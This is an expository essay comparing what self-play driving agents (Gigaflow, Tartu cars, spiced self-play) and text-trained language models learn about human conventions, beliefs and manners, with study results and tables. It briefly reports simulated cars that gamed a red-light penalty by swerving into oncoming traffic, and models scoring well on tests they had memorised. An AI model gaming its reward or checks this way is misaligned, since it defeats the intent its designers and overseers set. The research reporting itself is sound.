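*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Apple that tried self-play driving on a scale orders of magnitude beyond earlier work. In its simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and one neural network controls them all. These road users travelled 1.6 billion km during training, which would take a driver about 9,500 years. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and used no recordings of human drivers.

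Some skills appeared only after a great deal of practice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested agents on a motorway where an obstruction forced several lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes, and after 100 billion they all got through reliably. They also learned to zip merge, with cars from each lane taking turns. Everyone benefits when a queue keeps moving, so it makes sense that self-play would find some way to merge. It is less clear whether human drivers would welcome zip merging, since in some places they queue early and resent anyone who drives to the front.

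The researchers tested the network on three driving benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialised system on each. On Waymax, a simulator that uses recorded traffic scenes, it scored 99.16% on a measure devised by the Gigaflow team. Sisask and colleagues put the recorded human drivers at no more than 99.07% on the same measure. The Gigaflow car had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and its makers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and its fault.

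These impressive scores reveal little about whether Gigaflow had learned human conventions. The other cars in Waymax behaved only partly like human drivers, because they followed paths that real drivers had taken but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model set their speed, mainly from the gap to the car in front. The benchmarks also define good driving differently. For example, nuPlan has no penalty for running a red light, while CARLA penalises it almost as heavily as hitting another car.

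The same caution applies to Gigaflow's average of more than 3 million km between incidents, which its agents achieved in simulated traffic made up of copies of themselves. By comparison, American drivers have one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, or one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025).

Some of the rules the agents followed came from their designers. The designers rewarded agents for reaching a destination and for staying centred in a lane and aligned with it, and penalised them for collisions, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms in the reward.

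The designers also weighted these terms differently for each agent. Some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No agent could observe another's weights or destination, so each had to drive among others it couldn't fully predict. This setup resembles the cooking experiments of Strouse and colleagues, in which practice with varied partners made an agent better at working with unfamiliar ones.

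Gigaflow's network learned to drive on either the left or the right, so it didn't need to settle on one side of the road. The software randomly mirrored the maps during training, which turns a town that drives on the right into one that drives on the left. The network later handled recorded scenes from countries of each kind. It had presumably learned to follow whatever lanes the map showed.

### What the Tartu cars learned

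Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, with networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Their cars did much worse on the benchmarks, but the researchers also built scenes around particular traffic rules and watched what the cars did. These tests give more direct evidence about conventions than a benchmark score.

In 128 scenes, a car had to make a turn but started in the wrong lane for it. In all but one, it moved to the correct lane before turning. The map and the reward probably explain most of this apparent knowledge of a rule. The software planned each route along legally connected lanes and placed waypoints on it, and a car earned its reward only by passing within one to three metres of a waypoint. A car in the wrong lane would often miss them. The timing was also odd, because the cars usually changed lanes almost immediately for a right turn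 but waited until one to three seconds before a left turn.

Avoiding collisions explains much of the rest. The researchers set up 64 scenes with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk, and they counted the car as yielding in 85% of them. That includes the 71% of scenes in which it drove over the crosswalk behind the pedestrian, as well as the 14% in which it stopped. In the remaining 15%, it drove across in front of the person. Passing behind a moving pedestrian doesn't require any knowledge of crosswalks, since the same manoeuvre would avoid a rolling barrel.

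When the pedestrian stood at the roadside waiting to cross, the car stopped in 39% of scenes. The pedestrian wasn't yet in the way, and no reward encouraged the car to let anyone cross, so stopping might be a first sign of courtesy. But every moving pedestrian in the training simulation crossed the road on a fixed path, so the cars may have learned that a person near the kerb is about to step out. Hiding the crosswalk, as the researchers did with the stop lines, would help separate these explanations.

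The cars did not learn who has priority at a junction. In the stop-line scenes, the car on the main road gave way more than half the time, whether or not the lines were visible. The cars must have decided who went first in some other way, perhaps by their speeds and positions, which works when all the cars are copies of one another.

The CARLA benchmark, where the other vehicles were not copies, shows the same gap. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations by their cars. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had mostly learned to stop for traffic, and they treated the sign as irrelevant.

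Gigaflow's car very rarely broke the stop-sign rule on the same routes. The obvious explanation is that Gigaflow's reward penalized this, although Sisask and colleagues say the Gigaflow paper is inconsistent about whether it did. Gigaflow also had a larger network and had trained on CARLA's maps, so the reward may not be the only reason.

Cars can learn something other than the intended rule even when the penalty is explicit. The Tartu simulation represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised any car that crossed it. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and go round the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others happened because CARLA and the training simulation define a violation differently.

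Missing conventions become more dangerous when the other driver isn't a copy of the same system. In CARLA, two of the cars' collisions happened because the cars didn't yield at a four-way stop. In other scenes, a car pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming vehicle and braked. The oncoming vehicle braked too, and both stayed there because neither moved to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their cars relied too heavily on the cooperation of others.

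The researchers could add a reward for each missing rule, but some rules are hard to write down. They say they have not found a general method for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, since it might slow down because of the line, a bend or a vehicle that has already passed. Recordings of people yielding avoid this problem because nobody has to define yielding.

### Adding a little human driving

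Cornelisse and colleagues call their way of using such recordings "spiced" self-play. For the version with 30 minutes of human data, they took 200 nine-second recordings of people driving Waymo's cars. They inferred the driver's action at each moment from changes in the car's position, then trained a network to predict those actions. On its own, this network drove badly, reaching its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes with replayed human traffic.

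The researchers then froze this network and used it as a human anchor. A new network started from scratch and practised by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. In each situation that the new car got into, both networks gave a probability to every possible action. The penalty for departing from the anchor was

D = Σ τ(a) · ln(τ(a) / π(a)),

where τ(a) is the anchor's probability for action a, π(a) is the new car's, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose the anchor gives 80% to waiting and 20% to going. A car that gives 50% to each has a penalty of 0.19, while a car that gives only 1% to waiting has a penalty of 3.19. The penalty is therefore largest when the car has almost ruled out something that people often do. The researchers multiplied it by 0.075, which left the car free to depart from the anchor when doing so earned enough reward.

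The cars were tested in 10,000 new scenes where every other road user followed a recorded human journey. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
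| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the cars to thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the cars left the road more than twice as often, so the share of fully successful journeys hardly changed. With only ten minutes of human driving, that share fell. A poor anchor can evidently lead a car to make mistakes as well as adopt human habits.

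Self-play had already taught the cars to drive, and much of what the recordings added seems to have been a slower pace. Cars without an anchor finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while anchored cars took 6.4. Along the direction of travel, unanchored cars were 13.3 metres from where the human driver had been, compared with 5.6 metres for anchored cars. The sideways errors were much smaller, at 2.4 and 1.3 metres respectively. The unanchored cars hurried because training counted a later arrival as worth slightly less and nothing in the reward discouraged speed.

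Slower driving also made crashes less severe. Of the unanchored cars' at-fault collisions, 23.3% involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 2.0% for anchored cars. Cornelisse and colleagues report that in their videos, anchored cars kept a greater distance and yielded at junctions, which is closer to learning a convention. But the cars' inputs didn't include traffic lights or stop signs, so this experiment couldn't show whether they would learn to obey either.

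Thirty minutes of recorded driving was enough only in combination with self-play. SMART, a model that learns by imitation, caused at-fault collisions in 12.5% of scenes when trained on the same amount. When trained on the equivalent of 52 days, it still caused them in 1.6%. Self-play taught the anchored cars to avoid obstacles and reach a destination, and the recordings influenced which of many competent styles they adopted. Identifying a convention takes little information, so a small sample could plausibly have a large effect.

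*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, a model that was fitted to Waymo's recordings and took every road user in a scene as input. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, the self-play cars scored 0.710 without the anchor and 0.741 with it. The anchor's quality mattered surprisingly little. When the researchers replaced it with a small model that scored only about 0.64 itself, the cars still scored about 0.73. Similarly, Cornelisse and colleagues found that 30 minutes of human driving data raised their cars' realism from 0.680 to 0.725, and that more data did not improve it further.

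Realism scores measure how closely simulated traffic matches the recordings, which isn't quite the same as how well it follows conventions. Chang and colleagues give the example of a recorded driver who turned into a car park. Their simulated car continued along the road, which was acceptable, but it got a low score for its use of the map. The scores also don't measure whether pedestrians keep to pavements or use crosswalks.

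### When the other drivers react

Because replayed drivers can't react, they may run into a car from behind when a real driver would have braked. A test against replays therefore rewards a car for adapting to what the recorded drivers did, but can't show whether real drivers would adjust to the car.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested with cars that react, in 200 scenes chosen for their many crossing paths. These cars kept to the centre of their lane and used the Intelligent Driver Model to keep a safe gap. Thirty minutes of human driving helped less here, reducing at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%, compared with 4.9% to 2.6% in the same scenes with replayed drivers. Among the reactive cars, the share of fully successful journeys was almost the same with the anchor (89.0%) as without it (89.3%).

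This weaker result has two possible explanations. The cars may have learned habits from the anchor that suit people but are less useful among cars that follow a formula. Or some of the improvement against replays may have come from learning to avoid traffic that never reacts. Only a test with real drivers could tell these explanations apart. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would carry over to the road.

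In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-play cars just need more practice. They built a benchmark of 1,000 difficult scenes, including merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. They trained cars by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested versions saved along the way. Cars trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among cars of their own kind. Their collision rate was about ten times higher among cars that used the Intelligent Driver Model, and it did not fall steadily with training. The gap was wider for cars trained with extra rewards for comfort and lane-keeping.

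The self-play cars scored lowest in traffic made up of replayed human drivers. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines safety, arrival and quality of driving, they scored 59.5 among other self-play cars and 38.8 among the replays. Some of this drop probably came from habits that suited only other self-play cars. The replays could also have lowered the score, because recorded drivers can't get out of the way, but SMART got its best score, 37.7, in the same traffic. The self-play cars still narrowly outscored SMART there, so their general driving skill made up for much of this difficulty.

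The benchmark doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so it tests how cars deal with unfamiliar drivers more than whether they know the rules. Its longest training runs also had only about a tenth as many steps as Gigaflow's. Distelzweig and colleagues accept that Gigaflow's approach works well but attribute this to its varied rewards, which fill the training traffic with different kinds of drivers. Someone has to choose the range of driving styles, and if the designers choose it by thinking about how people drive, they are supplying social knowledge.

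### People in the maps and starting positions

The self-play systems differ in where they get information about human driving, and none of them does without it entirely.

| System | Roads | Starts and destinations | Traffic rules in the reward | Human driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Eight synthetic maps | Random | Lanes, red lights, stop signs | None |
| Tartu cars | Map of a real city | Random, with legal routes between them | Lanes, red lights | None |
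| Spiced self-play | Maps from recorded traffic | Taken from recorded journeys | None | 10 minutes to 30 hours |
| SPACeR | Maps from recorded traffic | Taken from recorded journeys | None | A model fitted to Waymo's recordings |

SPACeR's main experiment also had pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded human journeys during training, so even the version without an anchor practised around real human movement. Cornelisse and colleagues instead had their network control every road user, which makes it easier to tell what the anchor contributed.

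Their unanchored cars could still pick up a convention from the recorded starting positions and destinations. Each car's start and destination were at most nine seconds of human driving apart. If both were on the right-hand side of the road, crossing to the left was a detour, so the cars could keep right without any demonstration of it.

With an anchor fitted to 30 minutes of driving, at-fault collisions fell from 14% when the cars trained on 10 of these scenes to 0.7% when they trained on 50,000, a much bigger improvement than adding the anchor produced. But the extra scenes added both more varied bends and junctions, which would help a car anywhere, and more information about where people go, because the starting positions reflect what particular drivers did. The experiment did not separate these two effects.

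*SHRED* generates the starting positions with a program, which removes this source but not the designers' own assumptions. *TerraZero* points out that anchoring has the opposite drawback, because it ties cars to the recorded behaviour and leaves them less free to explore. This is a problem for an engineer who wants cars to drive better than people, but less so if the goal is for cars to give way when people expect it.

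A stricter test would remove lane directions from the map and any reward for following them, then place cars at random on plain strips of road. If the cars learned to keep to one side, researchers could repeat the training many times and count how often each side emerged. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a small version of this test in grid experiments, where some groups kept left and others kept right.

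## What human-written text adds

Sisask and colleagues' cars practised at length in Tartu without learning who waits at a stop line, which a learner driver can find out from one sentence in The Highway Code. People often state their conventions outright in manuals, etiquette books and complaints about other people's behaviour. A reader who already has the concept of giving way can learn from such a sentence the rule, which physics alone doesn't provide.

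Text also contains names and histories. A map of India's rivers and hills doesn't show that Calcutta became Kolkata, but a short newspaper report does. Text often gives people's reasons too. A recording of a car shows that it braked, and the driver's account may add that she thought a cyclist hadn't seen her. These accounts can be wrong because people forget, make excuses and sometimes don't know why they acted, but a learner can still compare thousands of them with what happened next.

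Verbs such as "thinks" and "knows" describe states of mind that no camera can record directly. "Marta knows that the wine is in the fridge" is true only if the wine is there, while "David thinks that the wine is in the garage" can be true wherever the wine is. A learner that sees both verbs in many stories therefore has evidence that beliefs can differ from facts.

### How predicting a word can require a belief

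Learning to predict the next word could teach a language model something about beliefs. A short story used in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) shows how. David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to serve it. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to supply the last word.

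During training, the penalty for each word is

−ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the next word is "garage". A model that keeps track only of the wine might give "fridge" a probability of 0.8 and "garage" 0.1, for a penalty of 2.30. A model that also keeps track of what David has seen might reverse those numbers, for a penalty of 0.22. Training reduces the penalty, so it favours whatever helps the model to separate David's belief from the facts.

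This pressure is weaker than the example suggests, because most beliefs in most stories are true. If David had watched Marta move the wine, both models would predict "fridge". If only one in 50 such sentences involved a mistaken belief, tracking beliefs would reduce the average penalty by about 0.04 per sentence. That may be enough over billions of documents for a model to learn to track beliefs, but it can reduce many other penalties more easily first.

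The model could also get the right answer without considering David at all. A good test has to make shortcuts fail, such as choosing the place the story mentioned first or guessing that wine is usually in a garage.

### Forty-one models

Trott and colleagues used 12 stories like the one about the wine, with 16 versions of each. The versions varied whether the character was present when the object moved, which place came first in the story and which came last. They also varied the final sentence, so that it said either what the character thought or where the character looked. Every version mentioned both places twice. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places:

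log odds = ln p(old place) − ln p(new place).

The log odds should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if the character saw it.

Of 41 open-weight models tested, 14 had log odds that depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best model chose the correct place 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, only slightly better than guessing. Of 613 people who each completed one story, about 82.7% chose correctly.

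Larger models were more accurate, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But the best model, which had 13 billion parameters, beat one from the same family with 32 billion. The amount of training text made no clear difference once the researchers took model size into account.

The models were poor at predicting which stories people would find easy or hard. The best one accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers between versions. With each of the 41 models, the researchers predicted people's answers better when they also took into account whether the character had seen the move. People evidently used that fact in a way the models' probabilities didn't capture.

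Both people and models were more likely to choose the old place when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for". One explanation is that "thinks" hints at doubt. If Marta says David thinks the wine is in the garage, a listener may suspect it isn't, because otherwise she could have said he knows. The study did not test "knows", so this explanation remains a guess.

This wording effect in people fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models, but the effect of seeing the move was larger in people than in any model. Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn what "thinks" tends to imply from how often the word appears near mistakes. Working out what David saw, however, requires putting the whole story together. If they are right, models learn the conventions of language from text more easily than they learn to keep track of another mind, even though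 text contains plenty of evidence about both.

The sample leaves out the leading commercial models, whose training data are secret. Seven larger public models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what the character had seen, but the best scored only 73.4%. All these models were trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. People may therefore get some of this ability from elsewhere, such as watching others, talking with them, or traits they are born with.

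### Beliefs and hints

Understanding a story often involves working out what someone means as well as what they believe. If a father walks into a flour-covered kitchen and says how clean it is, he probably means the opposite. Linguists call this inference pragmatic reasoning. If a model uses the same internal mechanisms to interpret sarcasm and to recognize false beliefs, training on text that involves either could help it with both.

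Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for shared mechanisms of this kind in *On Emergent Social World Models*. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tests correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tests at 0.68. This is weak evidence, because models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. However, a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its scores on tests of grammar and simple inference did.

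The researchers then borrowed a method from neuroscience. They gave 20 models pairs of texts. In one text, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In the other, a printed bus timetable is out of date. Both describe outdated information, but only the first has a person with a false belief. The researchers found the units inside each model that responded most differently to the two kinds of text, and switched off at most 1% of all units. For comparison, they switched off the same number of units that responded similarly to both.

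Switching off the belief-related units reduced accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off the comparison units did. Accuracy on grammar and simple inference did not clearly fall. This fits the idea that theory of mind and pragmatics share machinery, but contrary to one prediction, accuracy on pragmatics did not clearly fall more than accuracy on grammar and inference. The results also depended heavily on which texts the researchers used to find the units. Texts about what speakers intend should have been especially relevant to pragmatics, but switching off the units found with them did not produce the predicted difference from the comparison units.

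The same units also seem to matter for keeping track of objects. In the models tested, switching the units off damaged this ability about as much as it damaged theory of mind. Perhaps each model has a general system for recording who and what is where, and uses it to understand sarcasm and false beliefs as well as to track objects. Such a system could develop partly from text that has nothing to do with minds.

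### Everyday manners

Text may be a better source for conventions, since people often discuss manners. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing in a lift. The 555 American participants each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

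The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants were further from the average rating. When the researchers rounded the model's answers to whole numbers, which participants had to use, it was still closer than 553 of them. Three other models did nearly as well in August 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.76 points, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87.

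GPT-4.5 had to predict the average rating, while people gave their own, so the comparison doesn't show that the model understands American manners better than any American in the study. Someone who knows that most people dislike whistling on a bus might still rate it highly because she enjoys it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people judging appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is probably true to some extent, but it doesn't make the tasks equal. The obvious remedy, which they recommend for future work, is to ask people to predict the average too.

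Even with this caveat, the result is impressive. The models predicted hundreds of unwritten rules to within a point on a ten-point scale, although their designers hadn't programmed those rules one by one. The agents that learned to cook or drive by self-play had no comparable ability.

The models also made some large mistakes. The table shows the human average for five of the scenarios that were hardest for GPT-4.5, and how far each model's estimate was above or below it.

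| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

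Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Part of this is an artefact, because the researchers compared every model with the same human averages, which are typically uncertain by about 0.3 points. But that uncertainty is too small to explain why all four models' scores for mumbling at the movies were at least two points too low. More likely, the models learned the same mistakes from similar text.

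Strimling and colleagues offer some plausible but speculative explanations for the models' mistakes. Films and novels may contain more kissing in cinemas than real audiences would welcome. "Mumbling" usually sounds like a criticism, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. People who rated reading in church probably imagined people reading hymns and prayers, whereas the models may have treated it like reading a novel during the sermon. The mistakes aren't permanent or universal, since GPT-5 was almost exactly right about reading in class.

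### Ninety societies

American manners are an easy case for language models because Americans write a great deal in English. Three of the same researchers later tested whether models can predict how manners differ around the world (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*). More than 25,000 people from 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios in a survey, and the researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

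The models did much worse here. They estimated the differences between societies at 43% to 49% of the size the survey found. They were also poor at predicting which societies were more tolerant of a given behaviour. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect.

The low correlations are a more serious problem than the small differences. If a forecaster's information about societies correlates with the truth at r, the forecaster minimises squared error by making the differences between societies r times their true size, because larger differences based on unreliable information would add more error than they remove. At the models' average correlations, the differences should be roughly a quarter to a third of their true size, so the models' differences were, if anything, too large.

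In a smaller test with 16 societies, prompting the models in local languages raised the average correlation modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a particularly clean comparison because the survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in both. None of the models identified how the two countries differed, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

When the researchers didn't name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second-closest match. Yet these answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. The models apparently defaulted to a picture of American manners that was only partly accurate.

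They were also relatively good at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting, but bad at it on talking and reading a newspaper. Accuracy was higher for behaviours that people in the survey tended to call vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed on them. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviours. For example, a travel guide will probably warn visitors about kissing in public but is unlikely to explain how Algerians and Saudis differ on reading newspapers.

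The models may also have more knowledge than these prompts brought out. Eriksson and colleagues say their analysis can't distinguish missing knowledge from poor prompts or difficulty expressing knowledge in numbers. But the problem persisted with different wordings and a different rating scale, which is some evidence that the knowledge is missing.

### Memorised tests and altered stories

A high score on a famous test may show only that the test was in the training data. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) compare this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Each time the program fails, someone adds the right answer to the table, so its score keeps rising although it never learns to multiply. Companies can do something similar, deliberately or not, when they retrain a model on questions it got wrong.

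To test models on unfamiliar questions, Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates stories about people moving between rooms. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 were right every time on the classic story of Sally and Anne. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 75% and R1's to 87%. Familiarity with the classic story probably explains part of the perfect scores, but the models still answered most of the new questions correctly.

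The researchers also used much longer stories, with 100 events, and asked where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. All the models they tested, including GPT-5.4, did far worse on this than on a control question about where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Both questions have the same answer, but the control question specifies which event to look for, while the model has to work that out itself to answer the belief question. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra search rather than from a special difficulty with reasoning about minds.

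Critics have also changed familiar stories slightly. In one standard test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. Models that had passed the original test still predicted that Sam would believe the label.

Hu and colleagues point to an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though not as badly as the models. A reader may fail because the story has become more complicated, or because they assume the writer had a reason to dwell on the label. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the reader can't think about beliefs.

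The other reply is that newer models do better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven kinds of alteration, with two items for each, and tested four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models passed most of the items, but nearly all the models failed on two kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while Adu is out, Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look on the chest, and in its reasoning it called the story a classic false-belief task. A person who pictures the room may realise that Adu would presumably see the flower as soon as he walked in.

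De Haan and colleagues think that written reasoning makes models more reliable without giving them a new ability. In one of their examples, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and writes the label himself. Without written reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes because the label said so. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why, so it apparently could already work out the right answer but didn't do so reliably. The study had only 14 altered items, too few to show how common such lapses are.

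### Predicting a norm and acting on it

A system can learn a norm and still break it. A model that predicts how strongly people object to shouting in a library has learned something about libraries, but a robot running on that model might still shout in one. Strimling's study measured only predictions, not whether a system would follow the norms it predicts.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found a similar gap for beliefs. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters believed, but had difficulty working out what someone should do as a result. Those models are now old, and the finding concerns beliefs, so it is only indirect evidence about manners.

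The gap between knowing a social rule and following it matters a great deal for building a polite robot. It matters less for the question of what AI systems can learn from text, because people also know rules that they ignore. A driver who speeds still knows what the signs mean. However, some social knowledge consists of timing and judgement that a person shows only by acting. For example, someone may be able to explain perfectly when to interrupt a conversation but always do it a moment too late.

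### What people seldom write down

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, which researchers call reporting bias. A novelist is more likely to mention that someone slammed a door than that someone closed it normally, so a learner that took text as a fair sample of behaviour would overestimate how often people slam doors. Hu and colleagues note that reporting bias can lead models to give low probabilities to events that are common in real life.

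The mistakes about manners fit this pattern. People argue about kissing in public, but nobody has much reason to write that mumbling in a cinema is better than talking aloud. An unwritten convention can be as firm as a written one, and people may leave it unwritten because nobody breaks it.

Text is also vague about quantities. Driving manuals tell people to give way, but they rarely describe how long a hesitant driver waits before pulling out, or how far the car creeps forward in the meantime. Traffic recordings capture both, with timing to a fraction of a second. Cornelisse and colleagues needed only 30 minutes of such recordings to slow their cars to a pace closer to that of human drivers. Text is a good source for the rule and often the reason for it, but recordings are better for the strength and timing of what people actually do.

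### Testing which kinds of text matter

None of these studies shows which parts of human writing teach a model about people. The 41 public models differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of, say, novels or the word "thinks". Researchers would have to train new models that differ only in their training data.

For false beliefs, four sets of training text would go a long way:

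| | Stories in which people act on mistaken beliefs | No such stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Verbs such as "thinks" and "knows"** | Both sources of evidence | Words for beliefs, but no mistakes in action |
| **No such verbs** | David goes to the garage and finds no wine | Neither source of evidence |

Researchers should replace whatever they remove with neutral text, so that all four sets contain the same number of words. They should train several models on each set, because random differences between training runs can look like effects of the text. The test would use new stories and ask where someone looks, so that models trained without the verbs don't face unfamiliar words. A similar experiment on manners could compare etiquette advice with fiction, then test the models on scenarios that neither describes.

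Trott and colleagues tested models that others had already trained. They suggest that future work could add to the training each factor that might explain the gap between people and models. Psychologists have done something similar on a small scale with children. In a 2003 study, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained preschoolers to understand sentences that report what someone said, even when the statement was false. The children then did better on false-belief tests, although the training sentences were about speech, not thought.

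For language models, the most informative comparison would be between the two sets that contain stories about mistakes. If models that had read only about David going to the wrong place did as well as models that had also read what he thought, then verbs like "think" would add little, and a silent film of David walking to the garage might teach a learner much the same thing.

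## What the scientific literature and experimental records add

Researchers can test which kinds of writing teach a model about people by training it on only one kind. They have come closest to doing this with scientific writing. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a "STEM AI" that learns only from science and engineering.

What such a system would know about people depends on which scientific papers and data it is trained on. A paper on superconductors, a paper on jealousy and a file of button presses from a psychology laboratory contain very different information.

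| | General psychology | Conventions | Idiosyncratic social facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers in physics and mathematics** | Traces, such as how authors answer doubts in advance | Units, notation, academic manners | Names, universities, funders, old disputes |
| **Papers in psychology and social science** | A great deal, mostly as averages | Those that someone has studied | Places, dates and institutions in the studies |
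| **Raw records of experiments** | Strengths, error rates and timing | Few, mainly how to behave in a laboratory | Almost none, since researchers remove names |

Even a physics paper is partly social data, because its authors wrote it to persuade other physicists. It can also contain evidence about minds. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, but other groups failed to find them. A model trained on accounts of this dispute has an example of an intelligent person who apparently believed something false. But the dispute won't teach it everyday social conventions, such as why a driver stops at an empty junction.

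### Galactica

Meta's Galactica is an old model, but its makers documented its training data unusually well. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022, *Galactica*) trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Scientific papers made up 83% of these. The rest was mostly computer code, reference works, and databases of things like molecules and proteins.

The researchers dropped psychology, economics, history, political science, philosophy and sociology papers from one large collection because they were worried about quality. But the corpus still contained a lot of social material from other sources. Wikipedia supplied 5 billion tokens, and there were online questions and answers about cognitive science and economics. The researchers also added over 9,000 training questions from CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday common sense, so a high score on that test wouldn't show what scientific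 papers teach.

BIG-bench, a large collection of mostly non-scientific tests, is more informative. The table compares the largest Galactica model with OPT and BLOOM, two somewhat larger models trained on general text.

| Test | Galactica | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 65.5% | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| Physical intuition | 58.0% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Understanding indirect answers | 69.9% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
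| Identifying irony | 59.6% | 49.5% | 63.6% |
| Moral permissibility | 49.7% | 54.4% | 57.0% |
| English proverbs | 17.7% | 20.6% | 26.5% |
| Recommending films | 36.8% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Galactica's lead on indirect answers is surprising. If someone asks "Are you coming to the party?" and the reply is "I have to work", the listener has to infer a refusal. Perhaps a model can learn to make such inferences from careful argument about any subject. But Galactica's training also included reading-comprehension exercises and some dialogue, and Taylor and colleagues say they haven't separated the effect of such prompts from that of the scientific corpus. Films and proverbs, where Galactica did worse, depend more on facts about a particular culture.

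Exam questions show a similar pattern. Galactica scored 72.6% in sociology, 64.9% on world religions and 61.7% on high-school government and politics. Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind, scored 91.0%, 87.7% and 91.2%. In electrical engineering, both models scored about 62%. Chinchilla got five worked examples before each test and Galactica got none, but this doesn't easily explain why the gap was so much larger for social subjects.

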